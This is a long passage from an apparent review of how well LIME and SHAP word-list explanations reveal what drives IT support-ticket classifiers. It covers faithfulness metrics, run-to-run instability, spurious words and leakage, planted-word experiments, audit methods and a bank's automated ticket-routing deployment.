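If the listed words really drove the prediction, deleting them should lower the probability of the predicted label, and keeping only them should preserve it. Researchers measure the two effects as

comprehensiveness = p(full ticket) − p(ticket without the top k words),

sufficiency = p(full ticket) − p(top k words alone),

where p is always the probability of the label predicted for the full ticket. High comprehensiveness is good. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because it measures what is lost when the other words go. The table applies both to the payroll ticket, whose full text has a probability of 0.90.

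| Words on the list | P(high) without them | Comprehensiveness | P(high) with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| urgent, payroll | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| urgent, payroll, offline | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| payroll, printer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The plausible but unfaithful list in the last row scores badly on both measures, as it should. The other rows show why researchers need both. The second list omits "offline" but still scores 0.80 on comprehensiveness, because once "payroll" is deleted, deleting "offline" too changes nothing. Only the sufficiency score shows that the list is missing a word.

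Neither measure checks the weights. The three-word list would score the same if LIME's weight for "offline" were correct instead of too low. A good score therefore means that the right words are on the list, but an operator still can't read the size of each word's effect from it.

### A test on GitHub issues

The published test closest to ticket work uses issues from GitHub, where programmers report faults and ask for features. Heo and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI for Issue Classification*, took a transformer that other researchers had fine-tuned to label issues as bug, enhancement or question. They ran it on 300 issues, 100 from each class, and explained the predictions with LIME and SHAP. The model correctly labelled 94 of the bugs, 85 of the enhancements and 51 of the questions. Heo and Lee computed faithfulness scores only for these 230 issues.

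| Top words used | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, SHAP | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.162 | 0.040 | 0.281 | 0.377 |
| 10 | 0.227 | 0.077 | 0.227 | 0.306 |
| 20 | 0.289 | 0.130 | 0.157 | 0.219 |

LIME did better than SHAP throughout. Deleting its top five words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 16 percentage points on average, against 4 points for SHAP. But even deleting LIME's top 20 words lowered the probability by only 29 points on average, so the model often still had plenty of evidence for the same label. A list of five words therefore shows only part of what the prediction was based on.

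Leaving out the 70 misclassified issues is a serious limitation, because an operator most needs a faithful list when the label is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a test of faithfulness must work for incorrect predictions too. Heo and Lee did examine three misclassified issues by hand. One was a bug that the model had labelled a question. LIME counted the word "error" against the label "question", and SHAP counted it in favor. Heo and Lee preferred LIME's version because it would help a developer see the mistake, which is a judgement of plausibility. If the model had learned to associate "error" with questions, SHAP's version would be the faithful one, even if it looked confusing.

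The comparison between LIME and SHAP is also open to objections. LIME gets its weights by deleting words, and the test also deletes words, which may give LIME an advantage that has little to do with faithfulness in general. SHAP also removes parts of the text, but in this study its units were sometimes groups of words, such as "Describe the" and "trying to". The paper doesn't explain how the test handled these groups, so five SHAP units and five LIME words may not be comparable amounts of text.

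The gap nearly disappears when both methods work with single words. Delaunay compared LIME with a common sampling version of SHAP on 100 texts, using one small model. For pairs of sentences, where the model had to decide whether the first implies or contradicts the second, comprehensiveness was 0.663 for LIME and 0.658 for SHAP. For the synthetic medical notes, it was 0.464 and 0.453. SHAP did slightly better on sufficiency in both cases. These scores average over lists containing between 1% and 50% of the words, so they aren't directly comparable with Heo and Lee's, but they suggest that LIME's fourfold lead on GitHub issues is largely due to the set-up.

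Delaunay also scored lists of randomly chosen words, which reached a comprehensiveness of 0.195 on the sentence pairs and 0.056 on the medical notes. Both methods clearly do better than chance there. Heo and Lee did not score random lists, so it is hard to know how good a score of 0.162 is.

### Fragments are not tickets

If a classifier behaves strangely on text with words deleted, LIME fits its weights to that behavior. The resulting word list can still score well on a deletion test, because the test also uses text with words deleted.

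Delaunay's results suggest how much the form of the test matters. When a placeholder replaced each removed word, LIME's comprehensiveness on the sentence pairs fell from 0.663 to 0.577, while the score for random words rose from 0.195 to 0.297. LIME's lead over random words shrank from 0.47 to 0.28. Delaunay notes that the original training data for the language models in this test did not include the placeholder, whereas BERT-style transformers are trained on text with masked words. So whether LIME's own placeholder setting is better than plain deletion probably depends on the kind of model the desk uses and whether that model was trained with the placeholder.

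Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, studied the problem more systematically on seven language models and four English tasks. Their word lists came not from LIME but from attention and gradients, two kinds of numbers read from inside the model. For each text, they kept the top fifth of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They compared the kept tokens with 50 random selections of the same size and counted how often the kept tokens preserved more of the prediction. If an explanation is useful, this should happen in well over half of the comparisons.

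The result sometimes depended on whether words were deleted or replaced. For one Llama model on sentence pairs, the attention list won 86% of comparisons under deletion but only 43% under replacement. In 5 of 28 combinations of model and task, attention scored above 55% on one test and below it on the other. For a Qwen model on the same sentence pairs, both tests gave about 77%. Basu and Chakraborty reasonably treat such agreement as stronger evidence than a high score on either test alone. They found that the explanation won less than half the time in 18 of 56 deletion tests, which makes it worse than picking words at random.

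An operator's sense that a list looks right seems to be poor evidence that it is faithful. On sentence pairs where human annotators had marked the important words, Basu and Chakraborty compared each explanation's overlap with those marks to its win rate. In three models, the absolute correlation was below 0.04, though with about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a weak link.

The same problem affects some proposed improvements to LIME. *LIME-LLM*, which uses fluent variants, reports scores 34 to 135% higher than LIME's on three tasks. It measures agreement with words that people marked in 150 correctly classified texts, so the scores show plausibility. The largest gain is also odd. On a task about ungrammatical sentences, the new method scored 0.598, and a gain of 135% implies that LIME scored about 0.25. A random ranking gets 0.5 on this scale, and a method that merely failed to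 find the marked words would score around the same, so the scoring itself may partly explain the gap.

Fluent replacements can themselves change the prediction. In half of its 20 variants, LIME-LLM instructs the language model to choose words that push the prediction towards another label. If "offline" became "working again" in the payroll ticket, the new words, as well as the loss of "offline", might lower the probability of high urgency. The weight would then depend partly on the language model's choice of replacement.

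### When any one of several words would do

Delaunay's code words provide a check that doesn't depend on comprehensiveness or sufficiency, because the experimenter knows which words the rule uses. With one code word, LIME was always right. When the rule required two code words together, 98% of the words in LIME's top two places were the right ones. It had more trouble when any one of several code words was enough and all of them were in the note:

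| Rule | LIME | SHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both of two words | 98% | 100% | 23% |
| Either of two words | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| Any of three words | 57% | 100% | 40% |

Each percentage is the share of the code words that the method put at the top of its list. Each row is based on only 22 to 28 tests, which explains the uneven figures for random rankings, but the drop for LIME in the last row is large.

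The proximity weights may be part of the reason. When any one of three words is enough to produce the prediction, the probability falls only in variants that have lost all three. With the LIME library's default sampling, these make up about a quarter of the variants of a long text, and they are missing about 80% of their words on average. A variant missing 80% of its words has a proximity weight of 0.09, compared with 1 for the full text, so the variants that show the effect have little influence on the fit.

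Redundant evidence of this kind is likely in reports of major incidents. A message might contain "outage", "server down" and "nobody can log in", any of which could be enough for a high priority. LIME's list may leave out one of them or rank it below a word that matters less. The list is more trustworthy for a short ticket with one decisive word. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness by degree in this way. They expect that a counterexample can always be found for any explanation method, and would rather ask for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to be useful.

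### Different lists for the same ticket

Because LIME draws its variants at random, a second run on the same ticket can return different weights. For the four-word payroll ticket, the weights would typically change by less than 0.01 with 5,000 samples. This hardly matters, except that it could change the order of the tied words "payroll" and "offline".

Stable weights are harder to get for longer tickets. In Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem, the number of variants required for stable weights grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the number of distinct words multiplies it by 512. This is a worst-case guarantee, and LIME usually needs far fewer variants in practice. Halving the random error takes about four times as many variants.

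Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the instability on three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and three kinds of text. They used ELI5's version of LIME and left the text and the classifier unchanged between runs.

| Type of text | Average length in tokens | Variants per run | Words compared | Share still among the top words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
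| Sentences labelled for gender bias | 11 | 1,500 | top 2 | 87–93% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 | 2,500 | top 3 | 76–88% |
| Film reviews | 230 | 4,500 | top 5 | 82–83% |

For a film review, about one of the top five words changed between runs on average. The rows differ in the number of variants and of words compared, so they don't isolate the effect of length. Burger and colleagues isolated it better in a second experiment, where they changed the number of variants from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each list with the one from 5,000, using a similarity score that gives the top of the list more weight. The average similarity was 82% for the gender-bias sentences, 84% for the symptom descriptions and 71.5% for the film reviews. Part of the difference comes from the runs with few variants, because the lists for the reviews varied a good deal until the number of variants reached about 4,000.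 Burger and colleagues point out that earlier work with only 500 variants had made LIME look less stable than it is at its usual settings.

IT tickets range from a subject line to pages of pasted error logs, and for very long texts 5,000 variants may be far too few. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes LIME lists of 40 words for pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With 5,000 variants, the lists changed from run to run. The researchers needed about 50,000 to make them repeatable, which raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. With the ticket classifier of Lê and Ait Bachir, 50,000 variants would take about 11 hours of processor time.

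Faster models can process more variants in the same time. In Delaunay's tests, 512 variants took between 1.3 and 3.2 seconds on the faster models, so 50,000 would take roughly two to five minutes at the same rate. But 512 variants are too few to produce a stable list of words. On ten texts, the top fifth of LIME's words from 512 variants overlapped by only 77 to 79% with the top fifth from 1,024 variants. With 128 variants, the overlap was 59 to 68%.

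Several later methods try to get stable lists more efficiently. According to *Green LIME* (2025), S-LIME adjusts the number of samples until the result is stable. Others replace the random variants with real records similar to the one being explained, so every run gives the same answer. In one comparison in *ITL-LIME* (2025), the overlap between repeated runs was 79% for LIME, 97% for S-LIME and 100% for two methods that use real records. Those figures don't show how the methods would perform on tickets. *LIME-LLM* also points out that methods that stabilize the sampling generally still delete words, so the problem with fragments remains.

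A support desk can get 100% repeatability by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which variants the software draws, but every run then repeats the same sampling errors. To find out how large those errors are, the desk has to run LIME with several seeds and see which words appear every time. Words that appear in only some of the runs are poor grounds for changing a priority.

Retraining a model can also change LIME's lists, even when LIME's random seed is fixed. In *An Empirical Study on the Stability of Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, Shin, Aleithan and colleagues examined models that predict which program files contain faults from numerical measures of the code. They kept the seed fixed and rebuilt the models after changing the balance of faulty and fault-free files in the training data. On average, only 61% of the top ten measures for a file stayed the same. In one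 example, two models of different types both predicted that a file was faulty, but their top-ten lists shared only two measures.

Shin and colleagues regard such inconsistency as a sign that the explanations are unreliable. That may be so, but two models can reach the same prediction from different evidence, and faithful explanations should then differ. A desk that retrains its classifier and sees new words on familiar tickets can't tell from the lists alone whether the model now uses different evidence or LIME has made an error. It can run the deletion tests on both the old and new models, with random words for comparison, to check whether the new words affect only the new model's predictions.

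## Spurious words and whether explanations expose them

A faithful word list can still include spurious words, which predict the label in past tickets but aren't reasons for it. LIME correctly shows that the made-up classifier gives "urgent" more weight than any other word in the payroll ticket, but somebody still has to judge whether that word should move a ticket up the queue.

### One word, two policies

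To test a word, change it and check whether the facts that matter to the desk change too. Replacing "offline" with "low on toner" describes a different fault, which may deserve a different priority. Deleting "URGENT" from the subject line leaves the printer exactly as broken as before. For many words, however, the answer depends on the desk's policy:

| Words in the ticket | A desk where they give a reason | A desk where they are spurious |
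|---|---|---|
| "URGENT", typed by the sender | The form tells senders to write it only if they can't work | Operators judge urgency themselves, from the description |
| An executive's name | The service agreement promises executives a faster response | Everyone is entitled to the same response, but operators used to hurry for executives |
| "Payroll", as the department | Payroll faults come first in the last week of the month | Priority depends only on how many people can't work |
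| An email signature | It identifies the duty manager of an emergency control room | It contains the slogan of an office that happened to have many outages |
| "Describe the outage", printed on the form | Only staff who have confirmed an outage can open this form | Anyone can open it, and some people do so to get a faster answer |

LIME would give "urgent" the same weight, about 0.48, at both desks in the first row, because the weight depends on the classifier and the ticket, and neither contains the policy.

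*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious signal as a feature that encodes the output but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generated the data. The paper adds that deciding which signals are spurious ultimately takes subject expertise. This definition needs some care with tickets, because the labels came from operators' decisions. If operators gave executives' tickets higher priority, an executive's name has a real connection to the label and is spurious only relative to the policy the desk wants to follow now.

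Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem, because test tickets usually come from the same desk and years as the training tickets. A classifier that has learned the operators' old habits is therefore marked correct when it repeats them.

### The newsgroup classifier of 2016

The paper that introduced LIME contains the best-known demonstration that it can expose spurious words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a word-count classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using messages from old internet discussion groups. It classified 94% of the test messages correctly, but LIME's lists contained "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters instead.

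To see how much this mattered, they collected 819 web pages on each subject and tested two classifiers on them. One was trained on the original messages, the other on the same messages with many of the misleading words removed.

| Classifier | Accuracy on test messages | Accuracy on the web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

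Anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier, which barely beat a coin toss on the web pages.

The researchers then asked online workers with a basic knowledge of religion to choose the classifier that would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six messages, with a list of up to six words from each classifier side by side. The task had four versions, with 100 people in each. The word lists came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one, and the messages were either random or chosen to cover many important words. Workers did well in all four versions, and best with LIME and the chosen messages. No group saw the messages without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the word lists helped beyond reading the messages alone.

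In another experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each saw ten messages with ten listed words apiece, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next fifty, which produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. With the chosen messages, the workers removed about 200 words along each path, and accuracy on the web pages rose. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove, with 174 of the 200 selected by at least half of them.

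These experiments are dated, since they used a word-count classifier from before fine-tuned transformers became common. They also gave the workers two advantages that an operator lacks. The workers knew that their task was to compare classifiers or find bad words, and they needed only common knowledge to see that "Host" has nothing to do with atheism. An operator needs to know the support desk to see that an ordinary-looking office name shouldn't raise a ticket's priority.

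In a third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible clue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. No control group answered the same questions twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from a second look at the pictures.

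### Form text among the top words for bugs

GitHub issues provide an example closer to tickets. Heo and Lee counted which terms appeared most often in the explanations for each class in their 300 issues. For bugs, SHAP's top 15 included "Describe the", "Steps to", "reproduce the" and "Expected". LIME's list, which contains only single words, included "reproduce", "steps", "expected" and "behavior". Heo and Lee do not describe these terms as template text, but they closely resemble the headings of a bug-report form, such as "Describe the bug", "Steps to reproduce the behavior" and "Expected behavior".

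If so, the classifier may partly detect which form the sender opened. The form is informative because people with a bug usually choose the bug form, but a program could read the form type directly, without a classifier. A classifier is most useful when somebody has picked the wrong form, which is exactly when relying on the headings would mislead it. The word counts don't show how much this matters. To test it directly, one could paste the bug form's headings into feature requests and count how many the classifier then labels as bugs.

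Other terms on the lists are harder to defend. SHAP's terms for bugs also include "images", "githubusercontent" and "11eb-", which look like fragments of links to uploaded screenshots. Heo and Lee suggest that bug reports often include images, which would make a screenshot weak evidence of a bug. LIME's terms for questions include the greeting "hi" and the names of software packages such as "fastapi" and "httpx". The classifier has probably learned which projects attracted questions in the past. A classifier at an IT desk could come to rely on server names in the same way.

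With only 100 issues per class, a few reports about one package can put its name on the list. SHAP's terms for feature requests appeared no more than about four times each. Heo and Lee also removed single digits and terms with non-English characters before compiling the lists. This makes the lists easier to read, but an audit should keep these items because a stray digit near the top may indicate a problem.

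### Leakage and the resolution deadline

Leakage occurs when the classifier's input contains information that exists only because someone has already assigned the label. The classifier then does well in testing but worse in use, when that information isn't there yet. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. They argue that such a flaw is very hard to find by looking at the data and predictions, but much easier when the ID appears in the explanations.

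Leakage can happen in many ways with tickets. If a desk trains a model on the text of closed tickets, that text may include notes that operators added later, such as "escalated to the major incident team". New tickets don't have these notes. LIME would probably rank "escalated" high for some old tickets, and anyone who knows how the desk works would see the mistake. Finding such mistakes is one of the best uses of a word list, but the person has to look at training tickets, since the word won't appear in new ones.

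The model of Lê and Ait Bachir raises a question of this kind. Besides the text, it receives the time between a ticket's submission and its maximum resolution date, which they say gives information about the ticket's complexity and urgency. They do not explain who or what sets that date. At many desks, a service agreement sets it from the priority. If the agreement allows three days for priority 3 and a different time for each other priority, a three-day interval means that somebody has already chosen priority 3.

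A ticket's priority would reveal a lot about its urgency. Nearly all tickets in this dataset have the same impact, so most differences in priority would come from urgency. In the paper's priority matrix, for example, a single-user ticket with priority 3 must have high urgency.

The model's results neither confirm nor rule out such leakage. An F1 of 70.2% on urgency seems low if the interval reveals the answer, but several urgency levels may share a deadline, and scaling could have hidden much of the interval's information. The researchers mapped the shortest interval in the training data to 0 and the longest to 1. If the longest was a year, intervals of four and eight hours would become about 0.0005 and 0.0009, which a neural network may hardly distinguish.

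The simpler pipelines did much worse on urgency, but they couldn't use numerical inputs, so the interval may account for part of the gap. Retraining the transformer without the interval would show how much. A desk that wants to use such a model should also check whether the date field has a value when a ticket arrives. LIME's word list can't help with this check because it leaves out the interval.

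### Planting words to see which methods find them

Delaunay's code words came from an instruction to the model, but spurious words come from the training data, so other researchers have planted words there. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) invented marker words that did not occur in their data. They inserted the markers into copies of real texts, set each copy's label to match its marker, and added the copies to the training data, making it 20% larger.

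They planted three kinds of rule. In the first, a single marker determined the label. In the second, the marker counted only if a particular second word was also in the text. In the third, the order of two markers determined the label. The trained models correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts with planted rules, while models that had never seen the markers got 50% right. This is good evidence that the trained models used the markers.

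The next table gives results for the transformer BERT. Each figure is the share of planted words that a method ranked first (for a single marker) or in the first two places (for the other rules). The ranges cover short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments.

| Planted rule | LIME, 3,000 variants | LIME, 100 variants | Integrated gradients | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
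| One marker | 98–100% | 67–91% | 69–99% | 99% |
| Marker plus a second word | 59–88% | 54–80% | 50–62% | 87–99% |
| Two markers in order | 71–78% | 44–71% | 47–71% | 96–100% |

Both gradient methods need access to the inside of the model, because they measure how much its output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. Gradient length was almost perfect for BERT, but on an older type of network it found only about half of the planted words when a rule involved two of them. The best method therefore depends on the model, and a support desk can't assume that the method that did best in someone else's test will also be best for its own model.

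LIME almost always found a single marker when it had enough variants. For rules with two words, it scored 59%, which means it found little more than one of the two on average. These figures come from a version of LIME that replaces words with a token for unknown words. Deleting the words instead, as the LIME library does by default, gave worse results on average.

Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they chose markers that contradicted each text's original label. They checked this because the rest of a text could support the same label as the marker, in which case the marker wouldn't be the most important word. A more serious limitation is that each figure comes from a single trained model and a single run.

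Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, later tested ordinary words instead of odd markers. They planted actors' names in film reviews so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews. The names were in only 0.3% of the training reviews, around 70 texts, but inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor's name into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review when the wrong actor's name was inserted.

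A small number of tickets could therefore be enough to teach a classifier a spurious word. Lê and Ait Bachir trained on about 15,600 tickets, and 0.3% of that is 47 tickets. One demanding executive could easily send that many in a year. Real associations are rarely perfect, but in the film reviews, planting actors' names in as little as 0.1% of the training reviews still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points when a name appeared in the expected class only 80% of the time.

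Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether LIME's weights distinguished the planted names from random names. LIME did this better than integrated gradients and about as well as their own new method, which reads the model's internal components. Their method did better than LIME on another measure, which indicates how easily somebody could set a cut-off between the two groups of names.

These results are encouraging for LIME, but the researchers always knew which word to look for. An invented marker at the top of a list would strike anyone as odd, but a reader may have no reason to question an executive's name or a line from a signature, because both look ordinary.

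### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues studied that situation with images. They planted three signals (a small hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in the training data of models that estimate bone age from X-rays, assess knee arthritis or recognize dog breeds. To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the associated class. They classed a model as spurious only if more than 85% of the images moved. In the normal models used for comparison, fewer than 10% moved.

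They tested four kinds of heatmap, which mark the important parts of an image much as a word list marks words. They scored how closely each heatmap matched one that marked only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. With spurious models, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, so the heatmaps pointed to the tag when it was in the image. But the scores were still 0.41 to 0.81 with normal models, which did not use the tag. Somebody who saw the tag highlighted would often have blamed a model that was working properly. None of the heatmaps reliably revealed the blur.

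A heatmap cannot highlight a signal that is missing from the image. Similarly, an operator can learn that the classifier relies on an executive's name only from a ticket that contains the name.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group knew about possible spurious signals and the other did not. The table shows the median ratings for the classifiers that relied on a spurious signal, where lower is better.

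| Explanation | People not told of possible signals | People told of possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were less enthusiastic about the classifier than people who saw none, but they did not reject it. Among people who were warned, only the group that saw named concepts rejected it. The explanations that group saw give a score for each concept somebody has chosen to test, such as "stripes", so people don't have to interpret a picture.

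This study did not include LIME or text, so its figures can't be applied to ticket lists. LIME may well give fewer false alarms, because deleting a word that the classifier ignores leaves the output unchanged. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods on unknown signals, and its full title suggests that some of them may be effective. Still, the difference between confirming a suspicion and forming one helps reconcile Adebayo and colleagues' results with those of Ribeiro and colleagues, whose workers were explicitly looking for bad words or a better classifier.

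### How a desk can audit its classifier

The people who maintain a classifier can search for spurious words more systematically than somebody reading one explanation. A desk might start by running LIME on several hundred old tickets and adding up the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues score the overall importance of word j as

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ|),

where wᵢⱼ is its weight on ticket i. Suppose a word from an email signature has a weight of only 0.05 but appears on 200 tickets. Its weights add up to 10 and its score is 3.2. "Outage", with a weight of 0.60 on five tickets, scores 1.7. The signature word might never come first on any single list, yet it comes first in the total.

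Ribeiro and colleagues also use these scores to select tickets for a person to read. At each step, their procedure adds the ticket whose explanation contributes the most important words not yet covered. This avoids showing twenty explanations that all feature the same word.

Small errors accumulate in the totals because the formula ignores signs. In the payroll example, "printer" got a weight of −0.02 although the classifier doesn't use it. An error of that size on 500 tickets would also add up to 10. A high total is therefore a reason to investigate a word, but it doesn't show that the classifier depends on it.

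The next check is whether the word is associated with high priority in the old data. Suppose 200 of 10,000 tickets contain an executive's name, and 120 of them have high priority. The odds of high priority for these tickets are 120 to 80, or 1.5. Of the other 9,800 tickets, 1,960 have high priority, which gives odds of 0.25. The odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.25 = 6, a strong association.

Even a strong association doesn't prove that the classifier uses the name. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It found ten surface patterns associated with a label, such as a negation in the second sentence. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa, two transformers trained on the same data, relied on it. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on only six. A desk that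 changes its underlying model should therefore repeat the audit even if the training tickets stay the same.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether a model used a pattern by having an LLM remove it from the text while keeping the meaning, then measuring the change in the label's probability. Another LLM checked the edits. In a sample of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

Keeping the meaning matters because LIME's deletions often remove it. If deleting "outage" lowers the priority, the classifier may be responding to the word itself or to the fact that the ticket no longer describes an outage. Replacing the word with "nobody can reach the system" helps distinguish these possibilities because the ticket still describes an outage. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word patterns strongly associated with positive or negative labels in film reviews. Their edits changed the average probability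 by less than one percentage point, and they concluded that the model wasn't using any of the patterns as a shortcut.

The desk can replace an executive's name with an ordinary employee's. It should also insert the suspect word into tickets that the classifier had ranked low, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their tags. With the made-up classifier and a cut-off of 0.5, adding "urgent" would raise every ticket that lacked the word to high priority. Counting the tickets that change priority is more informative than averaging the change in probability, which could be large without changing any ticket's priority.

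Such edits also take far less computing time than LIME. At Lê and Ait Bachir's 0.8 seconds per prediction, comparing 1,000 tickets before and after an edit takes about 27 minutes. Running LIME on 200 tickets with 5,000 variants each would take more than nine days on the same processor. Support staff who already suspect a word can test it with edits without running LIME first.

Methods other than LIME can also produce the list of possibly spurious words. Ravuru and Srivastava had an LLM read 5,000 training texts without their labels and propose patterns as short computer rules. On a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, the LLM found mentions of six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset's creators had marked, while simple word statistics returned only insults. The LLM method can miss patterns of style or topic that don't fit into a rule.

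### Repairing the data

If the edits confirm that a word matters and the desk's policy gives it no role, the desk can repair the data and retrain. It can strip signatures and form headings from the text, replace names with a neutral placeholder, and drop every field that is empty when a ticket arrives. If operators used to rank executives' tickets too high, removing the names isn't enough, because the labels are still wrong and the classifier may learn them from the executive's department or job title instead. Ribeiro and colleagues saw a similar substitution when a classifier relied on posters' names in place of the headers. Somebody also has to judge a sample of the executives' tickets again with the names hidden.

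Another option is to rebalance the data so that the suspect word is equally common among tickets of each priority. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with the toxicity data and retrained only the final layer of BERT. Accuracy on the group of comments where the model did worst rose from 59% to 72%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The same method gave no such benefit on the sentence pairs. A different repair for those pairs raised BERT's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but only to 65%, on a test designed to defeat word-matching shortcuts.

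Eshuijs and colleagues tried to repair GPT-2 without retraining it. They switched off the components that responded to the actors' names, which reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by misleading names from 30 to 6 percentage points.

After a repair, the desk should repeat the edits and test the classifier on newly judged tickets. Accuracy on the old labels may well fall. The cleaned newsgroup classifier dropped from 94.0% to 88.6% on its old labels but improved on new material. A desk that accepts only updates with higher accuracy on old tickets would reject such a repair.

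### What an operator can see from one ticket

An operator who reads a single word list has little chance of doing any of this. In the example above, 2% of tickets contained the executive's name, so an operator who handles 30 tickets a day would see it about three times a week. Some of those tickets really would be urgent. The list doesn't show how often tickets with the name had high priority in the past, or what the classifier would have predicted if somebody else had reported the same fault. If the name has a small weight, it may not be among the top ten words.

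A tool could let the operator do part of the check by changing a word and seeing the new prediction, which takes one extra query to the classifier. If the priority falls when an ordinary employee's name replaces the executive's, the operator has good grounds to correct that ticket. But the result applies only to that ticket, and the classifier will treat the executive's next one the same way until somebody repairs the data.

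Operators know the desk's policy, which neither the classifier nor LIME contains. They can report words that look wrong, as Softtech staff did when they complained about "problem". A report button would take seconds to use, and if several operators flagged the same word, the people who maintain the classifier would know which edit to try first.

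## What people who handle tickets say about explanations

Operators have views about which words should move a ticket up the queue, and they can compare those views with the words listed in an explanation. A few researchers have recorded what IT staff, or people who study software issues, think of such lists. Their opinions are mostly favourable, though that can mean several things.

### Three meanings of "helpful"

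Suppose an operator sees the label "high" beside the payroll ticket and a LIME list with "urgent" at the top, and reports that the list was helpful. She may mean that she was glad to have it, that she understands the classifier better, or that she made a better decision about the ticket.

A researcher can ask an operator whether she was glad to have LIME's list of words. Asking is a poor way to measure understanding, because people can feel that they understand a model and be wrong. A better test is to have her predict what the classifier would return for a changed ticket. She could like the list and still fail this test. For example, if she took LIME's weight for "offline" at face value, she would underestimate how much removing that word lowers the probability.

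Better decisions are harder to measure. The researcher needs tickets for which experts have agreed on the right priority, and must compare how many decisions are right when the list is shown and when it is hidden. Even an operator who understands the classifier perfectly may not make better decisions with the list. If she already knew from the description that the whole payroll office was affected, she would choose the same priority without it.

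### Automatic routing at a Turkish bank

The most detailed evidence from working IT staff comes from Aktas and Yilmaz, who built IssueTAG for IsBank, Turkey's largest private bank, and its software subsidiary Softtech. IssueTAG predicts which team should handle a ticket, not its priority.

Before IssueTAG, 50 help-desk clerks took calls from bank staff and customers, solved the simple problems and sent each software problem to one of about 53 development teams. They looked up the team in spreadsheets that matched keywords to teams. Thirty support staff in the development teams were usually the first there to examine a ticket. They often sent misrouted tickets back to the clerks, and some went back and forth several times.

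On 12 January 2018, IssueTAG began assigning every new ticket to a team. The clerks could no longer change its choices, and support staff who received a ticket by mistake now forwarded it to another team themselves. By the end of June 2019, IssueTAG had assigned 134,622 tickets. Its average daily accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 86.4% for the clerks. The clerks' average includes about two and a half months in which their accuracy fell to 81.9%, because the bank had moved part of its core system to new platforms and changed which teams were responsible for it. Once they had adapted, they reached 87.9% just before IssueTAG replaced them, nearly five percentage points above its average.

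The mean time to close a ticket nevertheless fell by 20%, from 3.26 days in the two months before the change to 2.61 days in the two months after. The new forwarding rule may account for much of this, since it stopped misrouted tickets from going back to the help desk. Aktas and Yilmaz credit both the system and the new process. They also estimate that the clerks saved about five months of one person's work a year, at 30 seconds per ticket. IssueTAG went live without explanations, so these results are not evidence that word lists help.

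Staff also did not need word lists to start trusting the system. At first, IssueTAG was an optional button on the clerks' screen that displayed a suggested team, which the clerk could accept or change. According to Aktas and Yilmaz, three months of this gave everyone enough confidence to switch to full automation.

### What the support staff wanted to know

Shortly after the switch, several people phoned to ask why IssueTAG had sent them certain tickets, especially the misrouted ones. Aktas and Yilmaz had not expected these calls and added explanations because of them.

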